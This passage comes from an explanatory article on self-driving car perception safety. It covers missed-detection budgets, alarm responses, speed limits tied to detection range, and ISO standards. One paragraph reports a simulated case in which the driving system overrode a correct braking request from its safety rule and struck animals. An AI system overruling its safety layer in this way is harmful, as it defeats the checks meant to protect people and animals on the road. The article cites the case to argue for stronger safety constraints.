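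They base their safety calculation on the stopped-car example and repeat its figures of nine misses to lose the track and five more to crash, but they don't use those figures in the calculation. Instead, they count every single-frame miss in that region as a crash, and the resulting limit is about 2,300 times higher than the one from Salay and colleagues. The two calculations use different detectors and recordings, but most of the difference comes from leaving out the tracker.

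Because these predictive monitors are so weak, it is better to base the alarm on coasting tracks. A predictive monitor can add a reason for caution, but it should not trigger hard braking on its own.

### What the car should do when an alarm goes off

The car's response should depend on what has failed. If a single track in the car's path coasts or disappears, the car should at least not speed up until a sensor confirms that the space is empty. In the stopped-car example, the limit is 0.48 seconds because the car accelerates as soon as it loses the track. If it held its speed instead, it could go without the track for about 1.1 seconds at the worst moment and still stop in time. This rule roughly doubles the number of misses the car can tolerate after the track is deleted, without changing the detector.

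If the detector has become worse in general, the car should slow down until the budget fits again. The highest speed that leaves enough room is

v = a × (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

where d is the distance at which detection is still dependable and t is the total delay, including the misses to allow for. With braking at 6 m/s² and a delay of 1.2 seconds (seven frames for registration and other delays, and five misses), the limits are:

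| Dependable detection range | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 45 m | 38 mph |
| 30 m | 29 mph |
| 20 m | 22 mph |

*Perception Simplex* (2022) builds a similar limit into a separate safety layer that can respond to obstacles the main detector misses. The layer uses a simpler obstacle detector whose range engineers can verify mathematically. If an obstacle is 0.75 m high and the car brakes at 7.5 m/s², the paper's formula gives a maximum speed of 17.7 m/s, or about 40 mph.

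An alarm may not prevent a collision if the planner can overrule it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated encounter with animals crossing the road, in which a safety rule correctly triggered a braking request. The driving system scored its normal plan higher, and the car hit the animals. A safety layer should therefore limit which plans the planner may choose, rather than add another plan for it to compare.

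If the alarm persists, or no useful speed is low enough, the car should end the trip by stopping somewhere safe, which engineers call a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The car needs perception to find a clear place to stop, so it should begin the manoeuvre while the detector still works at short range. In a car with a human driver, the warning should come just as early, because an inattentive driver can't take over within the second or two that the budget leaves.

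### What safety standards ask for

The main standards require manufacturers to analyse hazards and provide evidence, but they do not set a maximum number of missed frames. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics and software. ISO 21448, often called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a detector failing to recognise an unusual trailer. Most runs of missed frames fall under ISO 21448.

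Following both standards, Salay and colleagues start with situations in which a certain behaviour of the car would cause harm. Under ISO 26262, analysts also assess how severe the harm would be and how often the situation occurs. The same run of missed frames can therefore be acceptable in a car park but unacceptable on a fast road.

ISO 34503 covers how to describe the conditions in which an automated car may operate. The version of this description that Salvi and colleagues use lists permitted and excluded conditions, and the car needs a monitor that recognises when it is leaving the permitted ones. They assumed such a monitor in their tests and did not build one.

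A braking budget can supply the limits for this description. For example, the description could permit 45 mph only where the detector is reliable to at least 64 m, a distance that leaves eight spare frames if the car brakes at 6 m/s². The monitor can then check whether the detector still finds objects at that distance in the current weather and light.
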